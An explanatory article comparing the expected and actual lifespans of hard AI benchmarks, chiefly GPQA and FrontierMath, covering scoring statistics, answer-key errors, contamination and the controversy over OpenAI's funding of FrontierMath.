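# How long the designers of hard AI benchmarks expected them to last, and how long they did

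## What a saturation horizon is and how designers express one

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most prominent benchmarks now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on subjects like mathematics, biology or programming. A benchmark is useful as long as better systems score visibly higher on it. It is saturated once the top scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer distinguish the best systems. A benchmark's saturation horizon is the time its designer expects, or implies, will pass between its release and saturation.

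Between 2023 and 2025, several groups tried to build tests that would stay hard for AI models. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath of difficult unpublished math problems, and the ARC-AGI series of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy. Some designers said how long they expected their tests to stay hard, and others only implied it. By December 2026, models had reached high scores on many of these tests.

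### How a score comes about

Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, sets out the rules for Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. For each problem, a model must submit a short computer program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing, however good the argument behind it. The score is the share of problems the model gets right.

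That score measures the model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. Epoch's harness lets the model run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and stops the model after a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Scientific American describes commercial systems with similar software built in, in which extra language models check the main model's work and prompt it to keep trying.

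Luck also affects scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, one through the public web app and one on Epoch's own harness. Each run solved six problems (13%), but not the same six, and together they solved eight (17%).

Contamination can also make a score too high. It occurs when a model's training data contains test tasks or close copies of them, so the model may reproduce an answer from that data instead of working it out. Designers usually guard against this with a private set of tasks that they never publish.

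One reason to want a test to last is the cost of building another. On an Epoch AI podcast, the host spoke of millions of dollars for benchmarks that approach saturation within a year or two. Another reason is that a model from 2024 and one from 2026 are easiest to compare on the same test. Some tests also serve as warnings of dangerous abilities. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) quotes Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as saying that by the time a test saturates "we need to have harder evals in place". Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, was more relaxed on the podcast, arguing that people learn something new even from a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release.

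### What "solved" can mean

People call a benchmark solved in at least three situations, which can lie years apart.

In the first, a model has passed the human baseline, the score that a described group of people achieves on the same tasks under stated conditions. Those conditions can change the result. METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, had people and AI agents work under time limits. People did better on most tasks, but Pillay notes that the comparison looked different over the first two hours alone. A test can also remain useful after models pass the baseline. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that models above the human level may still differ measurably from one another. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of optimisation problems, such as making a program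 run faster, where there is still room to improve on a person's best effort.

"Solved" can also mean that scores are nearing the ceiling, which is usually below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. The best-known case is MMLU, a widely used set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of its questions contain errors; in the virology sample the figure was 57%. A model that knew everything would lose most of those points, so the real ceiling is nearer 94%. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3% in 2024, so MMLU's headroom, the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable one, was perhaps a point or two. Models sometimes give the same wrong answer as a faulty key, which the same paper interprets as possible evidence of memorisation.

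Designers can misjudge their own error rate by a wide margin. When they announced their test, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) estimated in *FrontierMath* that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the corrected edition of June 2026 addressed errors in 42%. If correct answers to problems with fatal errors were marked wrong, the maximum score on the original test was closer to 70% than to 95%.

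Errors in an answer key can also hide a model's failures. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that leading models still got some elementary word problems wrong. Before the cleanup, a reader could easily have blamed those last few mistakes on the test.

The third situation, in which the test no longer separates the best models, matters most for a saturation horizon. Whether a test can separate them depends heavily on how many problems it has. The current Tier 4 has 43, of which Epoch has published two, leaving 41 for scoring. Each is worth 1/41 of the score, or 2.4 percentage points, so a one-problem lead means very little and can result from a single fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a bug in its grader for one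 problem and had to raise the scores of several OpenAI models.

The standard error of a score puts a number on this. If a model gets a share *s* of *n* tasks right, the error is roughly

SE(*s*) ≈ √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ).

To compare two models, square their two standard errors, add them and take the root. At the usual 95% confidence level, the gap between the models has to exceed 1.96 times the result. Akhtar and colleagues use this formula with a deliberately reduced *n*, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate their sample. With the actual *n* of 41, two models scoring around 90% must lie about 13 points apart, or more than five problems, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On a test of 2,500 questions, fewer than 2 points would do. (Both models face the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison can sharpen this somewhat.)

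Models can also be indistinguishable at the bottom of the scale. AI World reported that most leading models scored 0% at an early stage of Tier 4. Akhtar and colleagues call such bunching stagnation, and reserve "saturation" for cases where the top models are both inseparable and near the ceiling. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) uses a looser definition, treating a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80%. Models had reached that score on 27 of its 52 benchmarks, while the stricter index of Akhtar and colleagues rates 29 of 60 as highly saturated. These similar counts measure different things. Deveci and Ataman also observe that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their scores on it are high, so the evidence needed to date its saturation is often scarce.

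### The record before 2023

AI systems took five years to surpass people on ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that Fei-Fei Li's team established in 2010. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, appeared in 2018, and researchers considered it solved a year later. Its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, came out in 2019, and models matched people across its tasks within two years.

The next generation of benchmarks looked much harder. MMLU was released in 2020, followed in 2021 by MATH, which consists of competition problems, and GSM8K, which has 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. One GSM8K question gives the capacity of one class as 120 students and of two others as an eighth of that each, and asks for the total, which is 150. SciLogs' *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K just over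 two years after the test's release, but the gap, from October 2021 to March 2023, was seventeen months. MATH and MMLU, on which outside forecasters also made predictions, lasted longer, but by November 2024 the best models scored above 90% on MATH as well.

These tests drew largely on school, competition and examination material, and models were solving more and more of it, so designers turned to specialists. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, and offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. They kept only questions that current models got wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. Of more than 70,000 attempts to write such a question, about 13,000 went on to human reviewers, and the finished test has 2,500 questions.

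Filtering of this kind makes the launch score harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero. A new test that every model fails may be very hard, or its questions may reflect the particular weaknesses of the models used for filtering, and only testing later models can distinguish the two.

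### Reasoning models

Later models were of a new kind called reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a long chain of steps before answering. Earlier models could write out their steps if a user asked, but their developers had not trained them at length to do it well. To make a reasoning model, a developer has it attempt many problems with checkable answers and adjusts it to favor the kinds of reasoning that led to correct ones. The model learns to try an approach, detect an error and start again, which takes much more computing per question.

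OpenAI released the first public reasoning model, a preview of o1, in September 2024. Phan and colleagues found that o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, scored 2.7%. The effect was larger on older tests. Burnham recalled on Epoch AI's podcast that o1 completely saturated some mathematics benchmarks that were supposed to be hard. Designers who chose questions before that autumn had judged their difficulty against a different kind of model.

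### The forms an expectation takes

Designers seldom say outright how long they expect a benchmark to last, and second-hand accounts change what they did say. A fair assessment of their predictions has to start with the original wording, who said it and when.

Terence Tao's remarks on FrontierMath show why. In Besiroglu and colleagues' November 2024 announcement, Tao, a mathematician who had reviewed some of the problems, calls them "extremely challenging" and says that "in the near term" the way to solve them without a specialist would be for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, to work with AI and algebra software. AI World reports that Tao predicted the problems will "resist AIs for several years". Tao may well have said both, but only the prediction in AI World gives even a rough length of time. Tao was speaking as a reviewer, so neither remark is Epoch's forecast.

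Wording can also change between editions. The preprint of Humanity's Last Exam presents it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, replaces "final" with "expert-level".

A dated forecast is the easiest kind to check. Phan and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% on their test by the end of that year. A reader can compare this with the best score on the same questions as of 31 December 2025, noting the harness used. A lower score would not refute the forecast, though, because "plausible" is weaker than "likely". The forecast is also for a score of 50%, which is far short of saturation.

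The reader has to decide what a vague phrase means before looking at the result. "Several years" suggests at least three to most English speakers, so a benchmark that saturates in eighteen months contradicts it. AI World also quotes the mathematician Igor Pak as saying that some problems "will be solved within 5, 10 years", while others might stand for 50. "Within" sets a latest date, so early solutions to the first group would support his forecast. The second group has to be checked problem by problem, which an average score doesn't allow.

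Other claims are about a method and have no date. In ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a hidden rule has changed them, then applies the rule to a new grid. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI tests, describes this as a task "previously considered intractable for LLMs" until OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%. It does not say who considered it intractable, and whether o3 proved them wrong depends on what they claimed. The result is strong evidence against a claim that no language model would ever succeed, but it may support a claim that making models bigger would not be enough, since OpenAI had also changed the training. Testing such a claim requires knowing which systems it ruled out and whether the successful system is one of them.

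A prize for reaching a stated score, such as the ARC Prize for ARC-AGI, has a public threshold and rules, and there is a record of whether anyone has won. But a system can reach the score while breaking the rules, for example by using more computing power than they allow, and then the prize stays unclaimed even though the ability exists. A prize is also weak evidence of when its sponsors expect success, since they may offer it because they think success is far off or because they hope to hasten it. Epoch AI gave a different sort of prize at a meeting of Tier 4 problem-writers, with no target score or date, for which the judges considered, among other things, which problems they expected to "resist AI solution the longest".

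Designers most often express a horizon only implicitly, by choosing tasks on which current models score near zero and publishing them as a measure of future progress. FrontierMath began this way, with every model scoring below 2%. Such designers plainly expect the test to be useful for a while, but a low starting score does not show how many months they expect it to last. The fair approach is to report how long the test lasted, and to call the designers' expectation mistaken only if something they said shows that it was. Remarks they made after the scores came in can count, with some allowance for hindsight.

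Some designers do not commit to a saturation date. The open-problems branch of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collects questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, and Epoch says it does not select them for being hard for AI. Contributors estimate how long the best-placed mathematician, rather than an AI, would need for an even chance of success, and their estimates range from about a week to ten years. Tom Adamczewski, who develops a programming benchmark at Epoch, said on a podcast that the date of its saturation mattered less than what it would reveal about AI's abilities, and he would not make a confident prediction.

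## GPQA: graduate science questions that lasted about two years

David Rein and seven co-authors released GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. "Google-proof" means that a capable person from another field should usually get a question wrong even after half an hour on the web. One question, which Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reproduces, describes two quantum states that last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second, and asks which energy difference would let an observer tell them apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, calculate that the uncertainty here is somewhat under a millionth of an electronvolt, and see that only one option is larger.

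### How the team made and filtered the questions

Rein explains the process for writing and checking questions in NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a post he wrote after people on Twitter pointed out an error in one question. A specialist wrote each question, and another specialist in the same field tried to answer it. The writer then had one chance to revise it before a third specialist tried. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried to answer it, with unrestricted web access.

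The team paid an average of almost $100 an hour. Rein's rough budget allows 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 for each expert check and 20 for each outsider's attempt, or two hours per question in total. The outsiders actually spent more than 35 minutes per question, partly because the team offered large bonuses for correct answers. The project cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

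The full pool of questions is called the extended set, and the main set is a subset of 448. Almost everyone now uses a smaller subset, the Diamond set of 198. For a question to qualify, both expert checkers had to answer it correctly, or one of them if the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. No more than one of the three outsiders could have answered it correctly. The whole cost comes to about $600 per Diamond question.

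These rules select questions by how people answered them, whereas the adversarial filtering behind Humanity's Last Exam went by how models did.

### Which launch score belongs to which set

GPQA is usually cited with scores of 65% for experts, 34% for non-experts and 39% for GPT-4. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* wrongly lists both human scores as results for the Diamond set.

The experts' 65% is for the full pool of questions, according to Rein's NYU post. The team read the experts' explanations and found that experts had described making a mistake in a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the question's writer. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

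The team chose Diamond questions that at most one in three non-experts answered correctly, so the non-experts' average on that set can't exceed 33.3%. Their 34% must therefore come from a larger set, presumably the same full pool.

The sources are less clear about which GPQA questions GPT-4's score of 39% covers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives it as the Diamond score, while OpenAI quotes it for GPQA without naming a subset. Either way, GPT-4 scored 14 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

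Experts did better on Diamond than on the full pool. LabIndex, an unsigned online index of benchmarks, lists their accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. That figure somewhat overstates the experts' ability, because the team had already removed questions on which the experts disagreed with the answer key.

### What the designers expected

The team wanted GPQA to serve research as well as rank models. In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein says a major motivation for GPQA was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system whose work is too difficult or specialised for the supervisor to check. Sam Bowman, who also worked on GPQA, gives an example in Bowman and Schiefer's *Intelligence Testing*. A model that seems good at biology suggests new compounds to test against cancer, for reasons too subtle for its users to assess.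 The users have to decide whether to trust it, and its developer has to decide whether to reward the answer in training.

Bowman describes an experiment called sandwiching, which he credits to Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model, and the experts then check whether the group succeeded. GPQA suits this well because specialists can answer its questions and intelligent outsiders can't, even with a search engine.

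Belshaw's note *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research* comes closest to a forecast. It opens by describing the test as hard enough for such research on future models "significantly more capable than the best existing public models". Neither the note nor Rein's post gives a date for this. Rein did expect models to reach the test's ceiling eventually. He wrote that faulty questions reduce a test's range at the top, which could become a problem because models were improving at a "pretty ridiculous rate".

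If Belshaw's heading represents the designers' view, they expected GPQA to remain useful for models well beyond GPT-4, and it did. Models saturated the test in 2025, but that doesn't make the expectation wrong, because it didn't specify how much more capable the models would be or when they would arrive.

Strict sandwiching requires a model that scores between non-experts and experts, and the best public models did so for only about ten months, less time than the benchmark lasted. Researchers can still use an older model, or test how well non-experts supervise a stronger one, because the answer key remains valid.

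### From GPT-4 to 2026

Comparing scores over time is safest when one organisation has run all the tests. Anthropic reported 65% on Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran that model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It suspected that different test settings caused the gap. With a ten-point gap, models can appear to pass a human baseline several months earlier or later.

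The scores below are from Vals AI, a company that tests models and copied the original paper's prompts as closely as it could.

| Model | Release | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% |
| o1 | December 2024 (preview in September) | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 92% |
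| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95% |

In September 2024, ten months after GPQA's release, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 was the first model to beat the people with PhDs whom the company had recruited to answer the Diamond questions. It added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in general. OpenAI later gave the expert baseline as 70%, presumably that group's score. LabIndex gives a higher score, 81.3%, for the original checkers, and the first model in the table clearly ahead of them is o3, in April 2025.

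Scores reached 90% in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out, almost exactly two years after GPQA did. They have risen a little since. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still first on Vals AI's list in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis has measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### When GPQA became saturated

Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that GPQA "was only really saturated in winter of 2025, two years later". The scores support him. With 198 questions, two models that score around 90% have to be about 6 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Between April and November 2025, the best score in the table rose from 84.1% to 91.7%, just enough to count as a real difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.8 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, but at those scores the gap needed to be nearly 5 points. On Vals AI's numbers, no model up to September 2026 was distinguishably better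 than the leader of November 2025.

Deveci and Ataman's 80% threshold would put saturation earlier, in March 2025, but the test was still registering progress then. Rein's own judgement was close to Burnham's. In AXRP's episode *47* (2026), recorded in late September 2025, he called GPQA "mostly saturated or pretty close to it". OpenAI introduced a replacement, FrontierScience, after GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, and Vals AI has since stopped running GPQA on new models. By May 2026 Epoch AI was using GPQA as the prime example of an obsolete type of benchmark, while crediting it with "remarkable staying power".

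How much higher scores can go depends on how many of the Diamond questions are faulty. Rein reasoned that between 74% and 100% of the questions have an objectively correct answer, and guessed that the true share was near the top of that range. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% may be invalid. If 8% are invalid, a model that answered all the valid questions correctly and guessed on the others would score about 94%.

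GPT-6 Astra's score is four or five questions higher than that. The difference could be luck, or the estimate of faulty questions may be too high. Contamination is another possibility, since the questions have been public for years. Another explanation, which Rein offers in his NYU post, is that a model can learn to predict the mistakes question writers make. The question that started the argument on Twitter was about quantum computing and contained a misused term and an error in a formula. A physicist told Rein that the intended answer could still be identified, because any correct answer had to meet certain mathematical conditions. Models that get better at this score higher, but not all of their improvement is in science.

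### Why it lasted

Burnham attributes how long GPQA lasted to the effort put into making it. Several experts reviewed each question, people from different fields tested one another's questions, and someone was willing to pay for the work.

Expert review mattered a great deal, mainly because it raised the highest meaningful score. Rein advises treating the rate of expert agreement as the highest score worth measuring, unless there is reason to think the remaining questions are sound. For the full pool, that rate was 74%. If the team had published only the full pool, o1 would have been close to that limit in late 2024, and much of the next year's progress would have been hard to interpret. Discarding more than half of the main set probably kept the benchmark useful for about another year.

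The cross-field checks removed a different kind of weak question, one that was obscure but easy to answer with a search engine. Scientists writing about their own subject can easily mistake obscurity for difficulty. The outsiders scored 34%, only nine points better than guessing, which is evidence that searching didn't help them much. Models trained on most of the web would have found a test of obscure facts easier.

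Reasoning models raised scores on GPQA, but by less than on some mathematics tests. OpenAI reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, while GPT-4o solved 12%. On Diamond, o1 scored 19 points higher than the best version of GPT-4o on Vals AI's list. A likely reason is that GPQA questions require specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, and thinking for longer doesn't supply a fact the model never learned. Burnham made a similar contrast on the podcast but didn't propose this cause.

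The way GPQA's questions were chosen may also have helped it last. Discussing ARC-AGI, METR founder Beth Barnes argues in The Transcript Desk's transcript that when designers pick tasks because current models fail them, they tend to pick odd gaps in the models' training, which later models fill quickly. GPQA's designers picked questions that were hard for people, so they had less reason to expect a sudden jump in scores of that kind, although one benchmark isn't enough to prove this.

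This process isn't easy to repeat. Rein says recruiting was itself a problem, because the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. He thought giving experts much more time per question could raise the cost of such a test to around a million dollars or more.

### What a high score did not show

Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve questions like these, he would have predicted "much, much bigger effects" on the economy and society than he saw when models scored about 50%. He attributed the difference partly to his own naivety about benchmarks. But he also suspected a lasting difficulty, which is that designers can't fit the complexity of long, real-world work into a form that a computer can score.

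Burnham answered that people had expected too much of the test. A high score on GPQA is good evidence that a model can answer other self-contained, graduate-level science questions, but GPQA could not show how much this helps a working scientist. He added that investors had committed enormous sums to AI, so people who took the scores as a sign of something important were not wrong, even if they misjudged the form and speed of the effects.

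Models reached Adamczewski's 50% level by mid-2024, when they were still some 20 points behind the experts OpenAI hired, so his surprise is about models that still trailed specialists. Barnes's recollection is closer to a case where models had matched them. She remembers a time when models were in theory at PhD level, judging by benchmarks, but people who tried to use them for real work found them unhelpful.

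The length and format of the questions may explain why. Rein budgeted 15 minutes for an expert to answer each one, and each comes with all the necessary information and four answers to choose from. He has since worked at METR on measuring models by the length of the tasks they can finish. When he spoke to AXRP in September 2025, the best model on Vals AI's list scored 88% on GPQA Diamond. METR estimated at the time that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a suitably skilled person about two hours. Most of those tasks were in software.

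## FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3: from under 2% to nearly 90% in 20 months

On 8 November 2024, a year after GPQA appeared and two months after the first reasoning model, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath. Unlike GPQA's questions, its problems are not multiple choice, and each usually takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch tested six leading models at launch, and the best solved less than 2% of the problems. The six included the preview of o1, so the designers had already seen a reasoning model do poorly.

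### How Epoch built the test

Besiroglu and colleagues worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields Medal winners (the medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics) and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, had recently finished a doctorate when Epoch hired him in September 2024, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*.

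Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with a definite answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula written for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who skipped the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Many answers are therefore very long, and Pillay mentions 30-digit numbers. Specialists checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity, difficulty and shortcuts around the intended reasoning.

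Requiring checkable answers makes grading easy and objective, but it excludes writing proofs, which is much of what research mathematicians do. This became the main complaint about the test.

The problems fall into three tiers. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, told Pillay that about a quarter were at the level of the IMO and half needed a graduate education. The hardest quarter came from the research frontier, where only top experts could succeed and even they might need several days. By 2026 Epoch's description made the same tiers sound easier. They now run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones "suitable for an advanced graduate student", and research-level mathematics begins at Tier 4. Epoch added Tier 4 later, which may explain some of the relabelling.

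### A problem with a 25-digit answer

In one of the sample problems that Epoch published at launch, the solver must find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 and report the value of *p*(19). The pairs (*x*, *y*) for which *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) must form a curve that breaks up into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also have real coefficients and only odd powers of *x*, starting with *x*¹⁹ and ending with −19*x*.

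One piece is always the line *x* = *y*, because *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) everywhere on it. For nearly every polynomial of this degree, the rest of the curve is a single piece. An exception is *x*¹⁹, whose curve breaks into 19 pieces over the complex numbers, which the problem allows, but they are all straight lines.

A specialist would know, or could work out, that there is only one other kind of exception when the degree is a prime number like 19. It consists of the Chebyshev polynomials, a family that also turns up in trigonometry, and versions of them that differ only by shifting and scaling. The right one here satisfies

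*p*(*u* + 1/*u*) = *u*¹⁹ + 1/*u*¹⁹.

To see that it works, write *x* as *u* + 1/*u* and *y* as *v* + 1/*v*. Then *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) exactly when *v*¹⁹ equals either *u*¹⁹ or 1/*u*¹⁹. Each of the 19 complex numbers whose nineteenth power is 1 gives a way to satisfy this condition, and after duplicates are removed, the curve consists of one line and nine ellipses. The −19*x* term determines the polynomial's scale. Solving *u* + 1/*u* = 19 and putting *u* into the formula gives 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

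Nobody will guess that number, but a computer can calculate it instantly from the right polynomial. Almost all the difficulty is in knowing or rediscovering which polynomials split. A correct answer shows only that the solver found the right polynomial, not that they could prove there was no other. A model will get full marks if it vaguely recalls that Chebyshev polynomials behave this way and confirms on a computer that a small case works.

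### What the designers and mathematicians expected

Epoch did not say how long FrontierMath would last. Besiroglu and colleagues expected it to become "increasingly valuable as AI systems advance", and planned regular evaluations and more problems in the same range of difficulty. Those plans suggest they expected it to stay useful for more than a few months.

The announcement also included remarks by two Fields medallists, Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers. Both had looked at some of the research-level problems, so their remarks concern the hardest part of the test. Gowers said that the problems "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve" and appeared to be "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". Only Tao commented on what AI would be able to do. He thought that in the "near term" a semi-expert would have to work with the AI, but he gave no more specific timeframe.

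Epoch got longer forecasts, about mathematical research rather than FrontierMath, from interviews with the Fields medallists Tao, Gowers and Richard Borcherds and the IMO expert Evan Chen. All four thought that AI could in principle do research without people. Asked when AI would overtake human mathematicians, Borcherds ruled out the next year, considered the next century almost certain, and settled on "about ten years or so", which would be around 2034. He had heard strong chess players insist that computers would soon stop improving, and he gave little weight to mathematicians who now said the same about AI in mathematics. Epoch reports that Tao thought unassisted research was very unlikely within three to four years, though perhaps possible within a decade with investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

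Tao's reason was that models could suggest plausible strategies for a hard problem but were bad at learning from the ones that failed. Mathematicians publish their finished proofs and not their failed attempts, so models had little to learn this from. Epoch noted that the training behind reasoning models such as o1 might make up for this, but left open whether it would be enough. It was enough within months for a test with checkable answers like FrontierMath.

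The longer forecasts can't be judged yet, but by September 2026 Tao's already looked less likely to hold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes new results about prime numbers that the company's model helped prove. For more than a decade, the strongest proven result had been that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and the work with GPT-6 Astra lowered it to 186.

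In December 2024, Besiroglu predicted that any system that could solve FrontierMath would get close "within a couple of years" to automating many other fields of science and engineering. If the scores of June 2026 count as solving it, that would happen by about 2028.

### A quarter of the problems in six weeks

| Date | Model | Tested by | Score on Tiers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | best of six models | Epoch AI | under 2% |
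| December 2024 | o3, before release | OpenAI | 25.2% |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI | 32% |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini, high effort | Epoch AI | 11% |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | Epoch AI | about 10% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | Epoch AI | about 20% |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | unconfirmed | 52% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Epoch AI | 87% (corrected problems) |

OpenAI announced its result for o3 about six weeks after FrontierMath's launch. Epoch had published no forecast, but its team had clearly expected slower progress. The best evidence is that they said at once that they were surprised. Pillay quotes Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, calling the score "far better than our team expected so soon after release". According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025 by a former IMO silver medallist, Glazer was shocked and expected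 o3 to "crush the IMO".

The public could not use o3 until April 2025, and the released model did worse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch published its own result on 18 April, a score of about 10%. One difference was that OpenAI had used an edition with 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles before its release, confirmed that the public version "is a different model" and that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the public version for speed and everyday use.

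The extra problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If nearly all of those problems were still in the later edition, and o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the new ones, it would still have scored between 15% and 16%. The rest of the difference must come from the model, the computing it could use or the harness.

The smaller o3-mini had already shown the same pattern. OpenAI reported that it solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt when told to use Python, while Epoch measured 11%. Glazer explained in a comment under the essay that OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than users could, so both results can be right. By April, Glazer had found that o4-mini, which anyone could use, solved around 20%. Public models were therefore only a few months behind OpenAI's December result, so the dispute over o3 makes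 little difference to how long the test lasted.

It was harder to judge mathematical ability from the scores. The essay's author tried o3-mini on competition problems that require a proof and found it far from excelling at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In one problem, from a Hungarian contest for school students, a grasshopper jumps around on the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once. The question is whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive whole number exactly once. They can, because the grasshopper can always jump far beyond the numbers it has visited, make a jump of whatever length is still missing, and come back for a number it has skipped. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader solved the problem, but o3-mini got the answer wrong every time.

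The author blamed the format of FrontierMath more than OpenAI's methods. Problems with numerical answers tend to reward knowledge and accurate calculation, and the author had found while helping to select competition problems that creative ones are surprisingly hard to write in this form. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath agreed in general and added that some had answers that were much easier to guess than others. This mathematician had considered it critical to make problems guessproof, but another contributor, Daniel Litt, admitted that he had not fully taken in this requirement.

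OpenAI's figures for o3-mini fit this criticism. The model scored more than 28% on the hardest tier and 32% on the whole test, which would suggest that research-level problems were hardly more difficult than olympiad ones. But Epoch's runs showed a much higher success rate on Tier 1 than on the other two, as the designers had intended. Either way, the December 2024 result was a surprise both because models improved faster than Epoch expected and because some of the problems needed less of the ability that Epoch meant to measure.

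### Who owned the problems

OpenAI had paid for the test on which it announced its record. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and some of them objected, as did other researchers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions for 250 of them, and receives only the statements for the other 50, which form a held-out set. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

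Part of Epoch's defence was that its contract required it to get permission before naming OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or who could see them. The agreement did not stop Epoch from telling its contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch conceded that it should have been more systematic and transparent with them. It promised to disclose funding and access from the outset in future.

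The more serious question is whether access to the problems raised OpenAI's scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement between the two organisations that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps such a promise. The agreement also may not rule out milder uses, such as trying several training methods and keeping the one that does best on FrontierMath. The contributor who replied to the essay thought OpenAI was probably doing something like this, at least indirectly.

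A held-out set provides a direct test of whether a model has benefited from seeing solutions, because such a model should do worse on problems whose solutions its developer never had. Epoch AI was still finalising this set when it published its clarification after the o3 result, and the contributor noted in early 2025 that no scores on it seemed to be public. OpenAI has also seen part of Tier 4, but Epoch AI held back 20 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions.

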